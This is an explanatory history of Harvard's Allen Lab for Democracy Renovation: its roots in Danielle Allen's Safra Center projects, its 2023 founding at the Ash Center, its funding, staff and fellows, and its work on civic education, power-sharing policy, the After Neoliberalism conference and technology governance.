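# History of the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at Harvard's Ash Center

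## What is the Allen Lab, and which earlier Harvard projects did it come from?

The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation is a research and policy group at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government. The political philosopher Danielle Allen directs it. The lab is part of the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation, the Kennedy School's research center on democracy, which the political scientist Archon Fung has directed since July 2022. The lab joined the Ash Center in 2023, but Allen had developed much of its work earlier, mostly at Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics and partly on a national commission outside the university.

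The Ash Center grew out of two gifts, according to its *About* page. In 2001 the Ford Foundation gave the Kennedy School $50 million for work on innovation in government. Two years later Roy Ash, a businessman and former cabinet member, and his wife Lila endowed an institute for the study of democracy. Ash thought that scholars wrote a good deal about particular policies and too little about the nature of democracy. The center has since taken in several programs that began elsewhere, including the Allen Lab and a project on the governance of Native American nations that dates from 1987 and joined in 2019.

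The Ash Center's page *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* calls the group an "impact lab", which in practice means it tries to get its ideas used as well as published. The lab treats democracy as a standard for designing and judging all public policy, rather than as a separate policy field. It also assumes that institutions and civic culture depend on each other, and that reformers therefore have to work on both at once. On this view, people disengage from institutions that don't respond to them, and the institutions then respond even less.

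### Renovation and power-sharing

In introducing the newsletter The Renovator, Allen uses "democracy renovation" to mean three connected tasks: reviving civic culture, redesigning institutions to represent and respond to people better, and shaping public policy in every field to support healthy democracy. One example of institutional redesign is ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. New York City, Maine and Alaska have adopted it, and Allen credits a broad network of reformers for this, not the lab. Allen turned to the subject after a 2013 poll in which 9 percent of Americans approved of Congress. By then, Allen had been working on criminal justice reform for several years and had found it hard to get even cross-partisan proposals through a polarized legislature.

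Power-sharing liberalism is the political theory behind the practical program. Liberals have traditionally wanted to protect private freedoms such as expression, conscience and religion. In *Setting the 2025-26 Agenda for the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation*, Allen argues that rights of participation matter just as much, and that decades of policymaking by experts have eroded them. Allen proposes organizing institutions, policymaking and civil society around "intentional sharing of power". One of Allen's examples is Maryland's ENOUGH Initiative, launched by Governor Wes Moore. Communities form councils of school staff, safety officials, health providers, parents and others, who draw up the plans for local young people rather than leaving this to the state.

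Allen compares such policies to turning an ocean liner by a single degree, which eventually puts the ship somewhere else entirely. This makes the idea easy to apply but rather hard to test, and the essay contains no measure of how much power has to move, or to whom, before a policy qualifies. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation*, defines power-sharing liberalism more narrowly, as a paradigm for economic policy that prioritizes equal dignity, voice, community, sustainability and social relations free from domination. The broad sense fits the lab's history better, because the work that led up to the lab ranged from eighth-grade civics to genetics.

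### Two structures at the Safra Center

The Safra Center is a university-wide center for research and teaching on ethics. Allen directed it from 2015 to 2023, except for a year of leave in 2021-22, when Nien-hê Hsieh of Harvard Business School was acting director. Allen (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, reports raising the center's annual budget from $3 million to $6 million and adding "two institutional pillars." The first, which supported new ways of teaching ethics and civics, corresponds to the Design Studio for Civics & Ethics Pedagogy. The second, which supported policymaking that starts from ethical aims and involves practitioners, corresponds to the Justice, Health and Democracy Impact Initiative (JHD).

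The Design Studio was a hub for teaching projects that already had leaders. According to the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics' *Annual Report 2020-2021*, it covered levels from kindergarten to professional training and disciplines from the humanities to medicine and business. Allen was its founding director, and Meira Levinson, who works on ethics in education, took over in 2021. One member project, Embedded EthiCS, wrote ethics modules for computer science courses. Another, the Scientific Citizenship Initiative, tried to make civic engagement part of a scientist's training. The "anchor project" was Allen's Democratic Knowledge Project (DKP), which develops civic education for schools.

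The Studio mostly added contact between these groups. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *2022-2023 Annual Report* describes monthly meetings, shared research and teaching, and joint grant proposals. For instance, several projects had separately been asking eighth-graders or professional educators to examine their values, and members began to combine these exercises into one resource for wider use.

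In 2022-23, the joint proposals brought in nearly $5 million in new funding for the Design Studio's initiatives and nearly $1 million for the JHD. These figures are not annual budgets, since some of the grants ran for three years. The difference suggests that civic and ethical teaching was much easier to fund than the JHD's work, at least that year.

### The Democratic Knowledge Project

Sources differ on when the DKP began. Allen's curriculum vitae lists it twice, from 2004 with Allen as principal investigator and from 2015 with Allen as director. The Harvard Gazette's *Reframing civics education* (2020) traces it to research that Allen brought to Harvard in 2015, including a project on the Declaration of Independence. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Annual Report 2023-2024* credits the center with launching it. Most likely, Allen began the line of research in 2004 at the University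 of Chicago, and the DKP began as a Harvard project at the Safra Center in 2015. Allen had also founded a Civic Knowledge Project at Chicago in 2003, according to Rounded Globe's *The New Chicago School of Philosophy*, but the similar name is not enough to show that the DKP grew out of it.

For its first years at Harvard, the DKP made separate teaching resources. After Massachusetts passed a civics education law in 2018, schools needed a yearlong eighth-grade course. Allen told the Harvard Gazette that teachers were struggling to turn "all these pieces and parts" into a full curriculum. In 2019 the DKP began to design one with the Cambridge Public Schools. They needed each other because the DKP had the content and the teachers knew how to teach eighth-graders.

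The course opened with a unit on students' identity, values and agency, then covered how to write a constitution, the philosophical foundations of democracy, and the levers of change in government. It ended with students planning their own civic action. It included a video game, Portrait of a Tyrant, with six episodes based on the colonists' grievances against King George. By February 2020, 15 teachers were piloting the course with 1,000 students in eight districts. According to the Safra Center's 2020-21 report, the later pilot involved more than 2,000 students and over 30 educators in 14 districts, and the curriculum had grown to six units and 150 lessons.

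The best outside evidence for the quality of the DKP's curriculum is a state review. The Massachusetts education department had nine experienced civics teachers rate nearly 100 sets of materials for meaningful tasks, culturally responsive teaching, support for all students and usability. Four core curricula met the state's expectations, and the DKP's was the only one of the four to satisfy three of the criteria. But the reviewers judged the materials, not what students learned from them, and the department had also given the DKP grants.

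On June 1, 2023, the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics announced in *New Article Featuring the Democratic Knowledge Project* (2023) that the curriculum was becoming open-source. According to the center's 2022-23 annual report, the curriculum was released on an open-access platform under the title Civic Engagement in Our Democracy.

The DKP then left the Safra Center, and in 2023-24 it split in two. Its research and design work moved to the Harvard Graduate School of Education as DKP Learn, while a new nonprofit, DKP Launch, took over helping schools use the material. According to the Safra Center's 2023-24 report, the project had by then grown to a staff of ten and raised more than $14 million in five years from government agencies, foundations and private donors. Later work, according to grant summaries from the Graduate School of Education, included civic learning for the youngest pupils,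 teacher training, and a plan to extend the work to higher education.

### The Justice, Health and Democracy Impact Initiative

The JHD took its working method from the Safra Center's response to the COVID-19 pandemic. In spring 2020 the center gathered researchers from many fields to advise governments on how to protect health, the economy and civil liberties together. According to the Edmond J. Safra Foundation's *Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard University* (2022), this effort produced three policy roadmaps, 23 white papers, technical manuals and data tools.

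The center then tried to make the procedure permanent, with the think tank New America and Brown University's School of Public Health as partners. A JHD team would define a problem, agree on objectives, assign people, develop policies and tools, and hand these to whoever had to carry them out. Objectives came before policies because, the Safra Center argued, policymakers too often begin by assuming that they must trade one aim against another, when they could first set out all their aims and look for policies that serve several.

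The JHD's work on school reopening is an example of this method. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already issued guidance on what schools should do to prevent infection. A JHD task force of education, healthcare and epidemiology experts worked out who in a school system should do each part and how. Its toolkit included a practical guide, a statement by scientists and a memo on how states might spend the available money. The U.S. Department of Education included the material in its online clearinghouse of best practices. In *Safra Center for Ethics Honors Outgoing Director Danielle Allen at Symposium*, Tahilramani and Zhang of the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson reported that Hsieh, who co-directed the JHD, said at the 2023 event that governments had adopted the pandemic recommendations "at every level". Inclusion in the clearinghouse is a more modest achievement but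 easier to verify. Hsieh also said that the JHD had made empirically trained scholars comfortable discussing values with philosophers, and vice versa, which perhaps better describes what was new about it.

Tahilramani and Zhang date the JHD to 2015, and Allen gives the same year in a curriculum vitae. The Safra Center's reports suggest a later date for the initiative in its familiar form. In 2020-21 the center wrote that it had "expanded" the JHD into a partnership that year, which implies that something already existed, but it also said it was still building the structure. The Rockefeller Foundation's *President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2021) records a grant to the center for "building and sustaining" an organization to work on health equity, justice reform and democracy. Allen's policy research at the center therefore probably began in 2015, and the JHD probably became a working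 partnership with a set method in 2020-21.

By 2022-23 the initiative had four lines of work, which the Safra Center's report for that year sets out:

- **Alternative emergency response.** Some American cities send health or community workers, and not police, to people in crisis. The JHD brought local governments together to compare their programs, with racial health equity and public participation as the guiding aims, and studied a smaller group of them. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded the work.
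- **Economic dignity.** Researchers developed measures of wellbeing for use in policy, and began a catalog of the frameworks that governments use as alternatives to gross domestic product. They also took part in a Census Bureau program that builds digital tools for public problems.
- **Genetics.** A team proposed a stable definition of genetic ancestry, so that scientists would stop confusing it with race, and published on the subject in the journal Science.
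- **Responsible technology.** This group wrote white papers on technologies from blockchain to generative AI and launched GETTING-Plurality, a research network on technology and democracy that is now part of the Allen Lab.

The Safra Center closed the JHD in 2023-24, after Allen's term as director had ended, and said the JHD's projects could now continue independently. The Allen Lab is therefore not a renamed JHD. The lab's account of its record includes technology and economic policy but not genetics or emergency response.

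### "Our Common Purpose" and the division of labor

Neither Safra structure focused mainly on redesigning political institutions. The important forerunner for that part of renovation is *Our Common Purpose*, a report published in June 2020 by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an independent learned society. Allen co-chaired the 40-member commission behind it, which held 50 listening sessions around the United States. The report made 31 recommendations, and the commission's leaders set 2026 as the target for carrying them out.

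The word "renovation" seems to have become associated with the report after it was published. The subtitle refers to "reinventing" American democracy, but in the online profile *Danielle Allen*, Allen calls the report a blueprint for "renovating" the country's democratic institutions. The commission produced a concrete agenda for changing those institutions, and Allen stayed on to help carry it out. Civic education can improve what citizens know and care about, and the JHD could improve a particular policy, but neither changes how a legislature represents people.

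Allen's three tasks match three earlier bodies of work fairly well: the DKP for civic culture, *Our Common Purpose* for institutions and the JHD for public policy. When Allen left the Safra Center, civic education stayed with the DKP and moved to the Graduate School of Education, while the new lab at the Kennedy School took on institutions and policy. Allen describes the two groups as labs with a single mission, and their work overlaps. The Ash Center lists civic culture among the Allen Lab's areas of work, including policies to support civic learning from school through adult life.

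## When did the lab start at the Ash Center, and how has it grown?

The Allen Lab most likely started at the Ash Center in the summer of 2023. The center doesn't seem to have published a dated launch announcement, and its history gives only the year. The strongest evidence is a grant dated August 28, 2023, when the lab already had a name, a home and four areas of work. Allen had probably begun some of this work a few months earlier, when it had a different name.

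### Narrowing down the date

*Brief Curriculum Vitae* (Allen, 2023), from that January, lists no lab, no post at the Ash Center and no professorship at the Kennedy School. Allen was still directing the Safra Center, although one entry gives 2023 as the final year of the job. The phrase "Democracy Renovation" appears as the aim of Partners In Democracy, a nonprofit that Allen founded in 2022 to work in Massachusetts and nationally. Allen therefore had the name before the lab, and first used it for advocacy outside Harvard.

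The earliest trace of the work at the Ash Center is probably an undated biography of Allen on the website of More Perfect, an organization concerned with American democracy. It describes Allen as concentrating on two projects, the DKP at the Safra Center and a "Democracy Renovation Project" at the Ash Center. The biography refers to Allen's run for governor of Massachusetts, which ended in 2022, as over and describes Allen's 2023 book, *Justice by Means of Democracy*, as forthcoming. It must therefore date from 2022 or early 2023, when Allen still had the Safra job. The Democracy Renovation Project may have been the lab under a working title, or something smaller that grew into the lab. Allen's curricula vitae don't mention the project.

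In May 2023 Harvard's provost, Alan Garber, named the political theorist Eric Beerbohm as the Safra Center's next director. Beerbohm had already run its graduate fellowships for seven years and founded its undergraduate fellowship program. The Harvard Crimson's *Eric Beerbohm Appointed Director of Harvard Ethics Center* (2023) gave July 1 as the handover date. Neither that article nor the university's announcement, The Harvard Gazette's *Beerbohm appointed director of Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics*, mentioned a new lab, though the announcement noted that Allen would remain a University Professor.

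Eight weeks after the handover, the Hewlett Foundation, a private grantmaker, awarded $1 million to "The Lab for Democracy Renovation". The foundation's *Harvard University* grant page places the lab within the Ash Center and describes its members as already at work. Foundations seldom approve grants this large in a few weeks, so Allen was probably planning the lab and raising money for it before leaving the Safra Center.

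The foundation left Allen's name out of the lab's title. The Harvard Crimson was using the full name by November 6, 2023, when it reported on a talk Allen gave to a group of retired learners at Harvard. Allen explained the choice of the word "renovate" by comparing the country's political institutions to a house that Americans built together and live in. She said the house "wasn't originally built for everyone", so it needs more room. The lab itself probably didn't change with the name, since the Ash Center's *Reimagining Democracy Visiting Fellowships* page uses both names.

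*Brief Curriculum Vitae* (Allen, 2024) dates both the directorship of the lab and the Kennedy School professorship to 2023. Together with the document from the previous January, this leaves a window from January to late August, and July 1 is the most natural date within it. The Ash Center also took in Erica Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab in 2023, so it added two labs in Archon Fung's first full calendar year as director.

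Allen has not directed the Safra Center since mid-2023, but biographies can mislead on these dates because organizations often update the text without changing the heading. The Shanker Institute's biography of Allen, for example, is still headed "Director, Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics", although its text correctly names the Allen Lab. The Safra Center's page on Allen has the right years for the directorship but still lists Allen as co-director of the JHD, which no longer exists.

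### Who has paid for it

Hewlett is the earliest funder on record. Its $1 million was general support over 48 months, so the lab could spend it on running costs as well as particular projects. If the lab spread the money evenly, it would have about $250,000 a year until the summer of 2027.

The Hewlett Foundation awarded another $500,000 on June 21, 2024, for use over 20 months, according to its *Harvard University* page for the grant. The money was for a large conference on what should replace neoliberalism, the market-centered approach to economic policy. The foundation wanted scholars, policymakers, journalists and practitioners to set out a new approach, question it and apply it to current policy problems.

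The two grants come to $1.5 million, about a tenth of what the DKP raised in five years. The lab presumably also has money from other donors or from Harvard, because a quarter of a million dollars a year would hardly pay four staff members, let alone any fellows. Its page doesn't include a budget or a list of funders.

Hewlett's summary of the 2023 grant also lists four areas in an early version of the lab's agenda: how to govern new technologies, what kind of economy would suit power-sharing liberalism, "aspirational federalism", and how to rethink American democracy. The Ash Center's description of the lab's fellowships keeps technology and political economy and adds the renovation of governance mechanisms and civic education policy. It no longer lists federalism as a separate area, and Hewlett's summary doesn't define "aspirational federalism".

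### The people who connect the lab to earlier projects

Sarah Hubbard, the lab's Associate Director for Technology and Democracy, is the clearest personal link to the Safra Center. *About the Authors*, by Hubbard, Trivedi and Sharma, describes a career mostly in industry and government. Hubbard led teams at Apple and Microsoft that built products around AI, machine learning and intelligent devices. Hubbard had also worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, and done research with the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington.

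At Harvard, Hubbard held two fellowships at the same time, one with the JHD and the other with the Technology and Public Purpose Project at the Kennedy School's Belfer Center, a research center on science and international affairs. Hubbard thus already knew both the school that would house the lab and the Safra program that had developed much of its technology work. It isn't clear exactly when Hubbard joined the lab's staff. Allen's January 2025 CV lists an article on governing AI with Hubbard as second author and several other people from the lab as coauthors.

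Two of those co-authors were among the lab's first fellows. Shlomit Wagman was a policy fellow from 2023 to 2025, the earliest dated fellowship on the lab's page. Allison Stanger, a professor of international politics at Middlebury College, was a senior fellow from February 2024 to January 2026. The Santa Fe Institute's *Allison Stanger* profile also lists Stanger as co-director with Allen of GETTING-Plurality, the technology network that began under the JHD. Stanger's role therefore kept that network close to the lab after the move.

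Others had worked with Allen as colleagues or students:

- **David Kidd**, the Safra Center's chief assessment scientist, published with Allen from 2020 on trends in ethics education and on how civic education can help students form a civic identity.
- **Benjamin Barsky** was Allen's doctoral student in health policy, and later became a law professor in San Francisco and an affiliate of the lab.
- **Emma Ebowe and Brian Highsmith** were Allen's doctoral students in Harvard's government department.
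- **Eli Frankel and Woojin Lim** wrote a JHD white paper on decentralized social technology with Allen and others in March 2023. Both later appear among the lab's former student researchers.

The lab's page also lists David Knight, a postdoctoral fellow at Columbia University, as a former principal investigator. It doesn't identify the project, so his listing is weaker evidence of continuity.

Most of these people joined through a working relationship with Allen, and there is little sign that the lab absorbed whole teams from the JHD. Genetics was one of the JHD's four lines of work, but none of the co-authors on Allen's papers about genetic ancestry appears among the lab's members or alumni. The technology group's connection to the lab is much clearer.

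The membership list now shows less of this continuity. An earlier version of the Ash Center's page, which already included the 2026-27 fellows, listed Kidd, Barsky and Ebowe as current members. The newer version lists all three as alumni. Between the two versions, the lab moved nine people to the alumni list and added six student researchers.

### Staff and fellows in late 2026

The lab has a staff of four. Allen directs it, Darshan Goux is Senior Lab Director, Hubbard leads the work on technology and democracy, and Ryan Pell is the coordinator. Goux apparently joined in spring 2026, although the lab's page has no start date. Goux cannot have been on the staff when Allen was setting up the lab, because the Edward M. Kennedy Institute (2023), a Boston organization devoted to the US Senate, announced Goux's appointment to its own senior team in February 2023.

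Beyond its small staff, the lab has a much larger group of people with temporary or part-time ties. The Ash Center lists 28 current fellows and researchers and 39 alumni. Of the 28, sixteen hold fellowships listed with an academic year, and ten are students, including six undergraduates at Harvard College. The other two are Claudia Chwalisz, founder of the organization DemNext, and Matthew Victor, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

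The lab has two main kinds of fellowship. Research fellowships are for early-career scholars, which the Ash Center's *Careers & Fellowships* page defines as predoctoral students and researchers within five years of their doctorate. Policy fellowships have gone to people such as Beth Simone Noveck and Gideon Lichfield. The lab lets some fellows work remotely or part-time, so the number of fellows is a poor measure of how much work they do.

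The Ash Center runs a separate fellowship program, Reimagining Democracy, under Fung. Its fellows study democratic governance, especially new forms of public participation, while Allen's are supposed to advance the theory of power-sharing liberalism through their own research topics. The center acknowledges that the programs overlap and encourages their fellows to work together. The figures below include only Allen's fellows, both current and former.

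| Academic year given for the fellow | Research fellows | Policy fellows | Non-resident policy fellows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025-26 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 2026-27 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 12 |

All the growth in these figures was in policy fellowships, and it may not be real, because the page gives only one year for each policy fellow. Anyone who renewed a 2025-26 fellowship would appear only under 2026-27, making the earlier group look smaller than it was. Three renewals would account for the whole difference, and the page doesn't show how many there were.

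The list has other problems. It names Hillary Lehr as a 2025-26 fellow, yet the same page presents Lehr as a policy fellow in connection with a report from late October 2026. Ami Fields-Meyer, a former White House adviser, is missing from both the current list and the alumni list, even though the lab counts Fields-Meyer's *On Courage* among its fellows' books. For Sonali Nijhawan, a former director of AmeriCorps, the federal agency for national service, the list gives a later job but no fellowship year.

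The record is even thinner for the lab's first two academic years. Wagman and Stanger are the only fellows with dates before 2025-26. Another former fellow, Tessel van Oirsouw, held a visiting fellowship in an unspecified year. The lab has clearly grown from the small group around Allen in 2023, but the surviving lists don't show how quickly.

### Harvard Impact Labs is a separate program

In March 2025 Harvard announced Harvard Impact Labs, a program with a confusingly similar name that funds social scientists to work with leaders in government and the private sector. Spenner reported in *Harvard Announces Impact Labs* that it would begin as a pilot at the Kennedy School, co-directed by two of the school's professors, Allen and Jeffrey Liebman, who directs the Government Performance Lab.

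The model came from Stanford University, where Jeremy Weinstein started a similar program in 2018. Harvard worked closely with Weinstein to develop its version, and he then moved to Harvard and became dean of the Kennedy School. Allen would have known the basic idea from the JHD, which had also paired researchers with the officials who would have to carry out a policy.

The Allen Lab is almost two years older than Harvard Impact Labs, so the program can't have founded it or provided its first money, even though the lab calls itself an "impact lab". The lab's page lists no grant from the program, and the two known Hewlett grants both came before the program existed. The only firm connection between the lab and the program is that Allen has a position in both.

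## What does the lab work on besides technology?

In March 2025, the lab had three research workstreams besides Technology and Democracy: New Political Economy, Civic Education Policy, and Governance Mechanisms (Civic Tech Field Guide, 2025).

New Political Economy develops policies that fit power-sharing liberalism. These policies would combine markets, civil society organizations and government in different ways to provide public goods. The best-documented work is the Hewlett Foundation-funded conference that the lab held in December 2025.

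Through its Civic Education Policy work, the lab tries to make good civic learning available at every age and on both sides of political divides. The lab's Ash Center page includes the Roadtrip Nation documentary Living Civics and experts' comments on how stories can draw people into civic life. The item is undated, but the items around it are from early 2026.

Governance Mechanisms looks for ways forward on policy problems that are stuck because democratic institutions aren't working well. It takes its agenda from *Our Common Purpose*. In March 2026 Hillary Lehr, one of the lab's fellows, brought 25 experts to the Ash Center to map what a voter goes through to vote, as a first step toward improving the process. The lab doesn't assign this meeting to a workstream, but it fits best here, as does a commentary by Benjamin Barsky, who argues that government and civil society should share the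 response to nonviolent incidents instead of leaving most of it to the police. The JHD had worked on the same question, so that work continued at the lab, though only through one affiliate.

### How the list changed

The lab's 2026 page has four different headings, which were still there in late November. They group work the lab has done under the title "Our Record", so they may not be workstreams in the earlier sense, and they match the earlier workstreams only approximately.

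| Workstream in March 2025 | Closest heading in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| New Political Economy | Advancing democracy-supportive public policy | Merged with AI policy under a broader name |
| Technology and Democracy | Partly the same heading, partly "Building the foundation for stronger digital civic infrastructure" | Split, with digital infrastructure now a heading of its own |
| Civic Education Policy | Strengthening civic culture | Renamed, though the work listed is still civic learning |
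| Governance Mechanisms | None | No longer a heading |
| None | Cultivating new ideas and leaders in democracy renovation | Added, mainly for the work of students and fellows |

The lab has not explained these changes. The governance work did not necessarily stop when its heading disappeared, since Lehr's meeting appears on the same page.

### Allen's agenda for 2025-26

Allen set out the lab's agenda for the academic year in an essay in September 2025, a week after the assassination of conservative activist Charlie Kirk. She argued that the United States and other countries are living through an illiberal age, whose signs include political violence, governments that override constitutional protections, and intolerance on both the left and the right.

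Allen cites a Wall Street Journal article in which 93 percent of baby boomers said violence is never an acceptable response to speech, compared with 58 percent of Generation Z. Allen takes this as a sign that the norm against such violence is fading. That may be right, but the figures compare age groups at one moment, and young people may always have been more permissive.

Allen gives several causes. Neoliberal economic policy sent most of the gains from growth to a few people and shrank the middle class. The framers of the Constitution had counted on distance to keep extreme factions apart, and communication technology removed that safeguard. Migration strained both the countries people left and the ones they moved to. But Allen emphasizes most that policymakers failed to keep ordinary people involved in decisions. She argues that once institutions seem to belong to a small elite, they lose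 legitimacy and stop getting the information they need, so policy gets worse in every field.

The remedy depends heavily on that last cause. If economics or migration caused most of the damage, sharing power would help only indirectly. The essay doesn't estimate how much each cause matters.

The lab looks for "exemplary policies", existing laws and programs that move power away from experts or companies and toward the people affected. Allen gives two examples, a Utah law from a Republican governor and a Maryland program from a Democratic one, to show that the approach can cross party lines. At that point it was too early to know much about the results of either, because the Utah law had not taken effect and the Maryland program was less than two years old.

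### Utah's Digital Choice Act

The Utah law is meant to make it easier to leave a social media service. People who switch usually lose their contacts and their history, so they stay. Sarah Hubbard of the lab explains in the Ash Center's *Utah Digital Choice Act* that companies have deliberately made switching hard. The state House passed the bill 64 to 1, Governor Spencer Cox signed it in March 2025, and it took effect on July 1, 2026.

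The text, the Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), contains two main requirements:

- **Portability.** Users can ask for a copy of their personal data in a form they can take elsewhere. The copy must include their "social graph", which covers their connections, posts and reactions.
- **Interoperability.** Companies must provide an interface through which users can choose to share data between services on a continuing basis. It has to use an open protocol, a public technical standard free of license fees and patents. Email already works in roughly this way, which is why someone with a Gmail account can write to someone on Outlook.

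This law gives more power to users in Utah and to smaller companies that want to attract them. The legislature found that people have a right to "control and move" their data, but companies can keep their ranking algorithms and whatever they have inferred about a user, so Allen's description of the change as giving users "ownership" of their data is a little too strong. The state's consumer protection division can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation. Whether the fines matter to a large company depends on how the division counts violations, and the legislature gave the division no extra money to enforce the law.

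On March 3, 2026, before the law had taken effect, John D. Johnson proposed a version of the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) that would have repealed the law. Two days later, Wayne Harper proposed a substitute that revised it instead. The legislature's final bill takes effect in July 2027.

The revision helps users in some ways. They will be able to choose to move only part of their data, companies will have five business days to answer a request for a copy, and other people will have to consent before their data travels as part of someone else's social graph. But companies will no longer have to offer competitors an equivalent of their own internal interfaces. The revision also states that no company has to accept incoming data, so a user could get a complete copy of their data from one service and find that the next one won't take it.

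Nothing suggests that the lab helped write the law. Hubbard published the explainer after the law passed and describes no role for the lab.

### Maryland's ENOUGH Initiative

ENOUGH, which is based on a 2024 Maryland law, funds local organizations to reduce child poverty. *ENOUGH Initiative Overview*, from the Maryland Governor's Office for Children, reports an initial commitment of more than $100 million over four years from public, philanthropic and private sources. The first grants totaled $13.1 million and went to 27 organizations in 12 counties, according to *Governor Moore Announces Inaugural ENOUGH Grant Awardees*, from the Maryland Governor's Office.

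The communities have used the money in different ways. In Frederick, they spent $60,000 on a refrigerated van to deliver fresh produce. The South End of Hagerstown had one licensed family childcare provider, with eight places, and the community found and licensed a second center that tripled the number of places, according to the Maryland Governor's Office for Children. A state agency might not have made either of these a top priority.

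The state still decides which communities can take part. The Baltimore Sun reports that a community qualifies only if more than 30 percent of its children live in poverty and it has a qualifying community school. In each community, a lead organization called the "Community Quarterback" manages the grant. Power therefore moves from the state to local organizations, and how much of it reaches poor families depends on how those organizations work.

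The program has grown since Allen wrote about it. The state announced more than $19 million for the second year, and the Maryland Governor's Office for Children invited new communities to apply for grants starting in October 2026. The Governor's Office claims a return of more than three to one on the state's initial investment. That figure counts money the communities attracted, apparently including other state grants, and doesn't measure any fall in poverty. When The Baltimore Sun asked how the state would account for the spending, Governor Wes Moore said that running the program through one office gave it "clear lines of accountability".

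Allen traces the design to Geoffrey Canada's Harlem Children's Zone in New York and does not claim that the lab had any part in it. In both states, the lab seems to have picked out a policy that others had made.

### The "After Neoliberalism" conference

The lab organized the conference "After Neoliberalism: From Left to Right", held at Harvard on December 11 and 12, 2025. More than 300 people attended, according to the Ash Center's *After Neoliberalism Conference Demonstrates Promise of Pluralism*. In the Ash Center's *After Neoliberalism* (2025), the organizers said they would compare rival ideas for the economy without endorsing one. These ideas included power-sharing liberalism, "inclusive abundance" and the "patriot economy".

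The speakers held a wide range of political views and included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Dani Rodrik, the chief economist of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, a labor organizer, and analysts from the conservative Heritage Foundation and Manhattan Institute. The Ash Center's *VIDEOS* describes Rebecca Henderson of Harvard Business School agreeing with the conservative Oren Cass that the distribution of wealth matters as well as its size. In Harvard Magazine's *At Harvard, AI Meets “Post-Neoliberalism”*, Matt Stoller, a critic of monopolies, attacks an economy built around the stock market, but Allison Schrager of the Manhattan Institute replies that 60 percent of the population owns stock.

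The historian Quinn Slobodian thought there was too little of this. In *Post-Neoliberalism is the New Centrism*, he objects that the organizers took the end of neoliberalism for granted and then looked for a vague consensus about community, storytelling and place. He also complains that climate change and racial justice went unmentioned, and that nobody had a practical plan for challenging financial markets. The last complaint seems somewhat overstated for the event as a whole, since Rodrik favored a wealth tax and Benkler, in *After Neoliberalism*, called for "significant socialization" of credit and labor markets.

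At a Harvard conference, Allen defined neoliberalism as trade liberalization, globalization and reliance on markets to solve problems, and said it was over "because politics has gotten rid of it". The Editors' *Heritage Foundation Christian Touts “Tech-Free Sabbaths” at Harvard Conference* (2025), written from a much more pro-market position, praised her for bringing conservatives to Harvard but also doubted this claim, arguing that the country still has the capitalist economy it always had. Slobodian agrees with Allen about trade, but his argument is stronger on the power of finance and large technology companies, since a change in government policy doesn't by itself take that power away.

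### Does participation favor people who already have power?

In the podcast interview *Danielle Allen on Why Technocratic Liberalism Failed*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk put a more basic objection to Allen. He pointed out that the people who take part in decisions tend to have more money, education and free time than everyone else. Housing is the obvious example, because neighbors use hearings and environmental reviews to block new homes, and the people who would have lived in them have no say.

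Allen answered that bad designs for participation don't discredit participation itself. A good design has to balance inclusion with "energy", by which she seems to mean the capacity to reach a decision and act on it. In the housing case, a suburb's decision affects a whole region, so the decision belongs at a higher level of government. Allen also wants employers to give people time for civic life, for example by letting employees keep their jobs at three-quarters time for a few years while they serve in municipal office.

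This answer is good on housing but less convincing on class, because people with more education and confidence might still dominate a meeting that everyone had time to attend. Allen said her labs were studying which forms of participation are more efficient, but she didn't name one that solves this problem.

### Advocacy outside the lab

Allen also campaigns for changes in the law outside the lab. Her nonprofit, Partners In Democracy, and the Coalition for a Healthy Democracy are both separate from the lab. According to the Election Reformers Network's *The Promise of All-Party Primaries for Massachusetts*, the coalition led the campaign for Question 3 on the November 2026 Massachusetts ballot. The measure would have replaced party primaries for state elections with a single primary open to all candidates and voters, with the top two candidates advancing to the general election.

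Allen's case for Question 3 draws on her political theory. She told Mounk that a small group tends to take control of every institution over time. Primaries improved matters by taking nominations away from party bosses, but gerrymandering and low turnout have since let small, more extreme blocs capture them. Both major parties, powerful unions and progressive groups opposed Question 3, CommonWealth Beacon reported. Ruiz-Macias (2026), in *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions*, credits Allen with spearheading the measure and reports that 61 percent of voters rejected it.

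Mounk asked Allen whether political theorists should help politicians win or only work out good reforms. She replied that she keeps her roles separate, with different email addresses and phone numbers. As a theorist, she tries to work out what serves the general welfare and offers her answer to every party, and she campaigns as a citizen. This keeps the lab separate from her campaign work, and the lab doesn't list Question 3 in its record. But Allen describes her theory and her work in Massachusetts as parts of the same effort to renovate democracy.

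## What part do technology and AI play in the lab's work?

Technology is probably the lab's largest area of research, with its own associate director and a research network of about 30 people. In the Ash Center press release *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, the lab describes its focus as how emerging technologies interact with democratic institutions, civic life and public governance, which leaves out a good deal of its work on the economy and civic education. Most of the technology work addresses how a democracy should govern new technologies and how it can use them to govern better, two questions that Allen and others took up shortly before the lab existed.

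### GETTING-Plurality

The research network's full name, Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality, covers both how to govern technology and how to use technology in governance. "Plurality" is the idea that intelligence takes many forms and that technology should build on this variety instead of replacing it with one central system.

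The Safra Center launched the network in spring 2023 as part of the JHD's work on responsible technology. *News of the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics* (2023) reported the launch on April 3. The center's link to the network's founding white paper, on decentralized social technologies, contains the date March 18, so the launch was most likely in March, about three months before Allen left the center.

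The launch announcement, the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, listed four areas of focus:

- the ethics and governance of generative foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots
- digital tools for sharing ownership and governance more equitably
- strategies for American agencies, multinational agencies and global regulators, both for governing technology and for innovating with it
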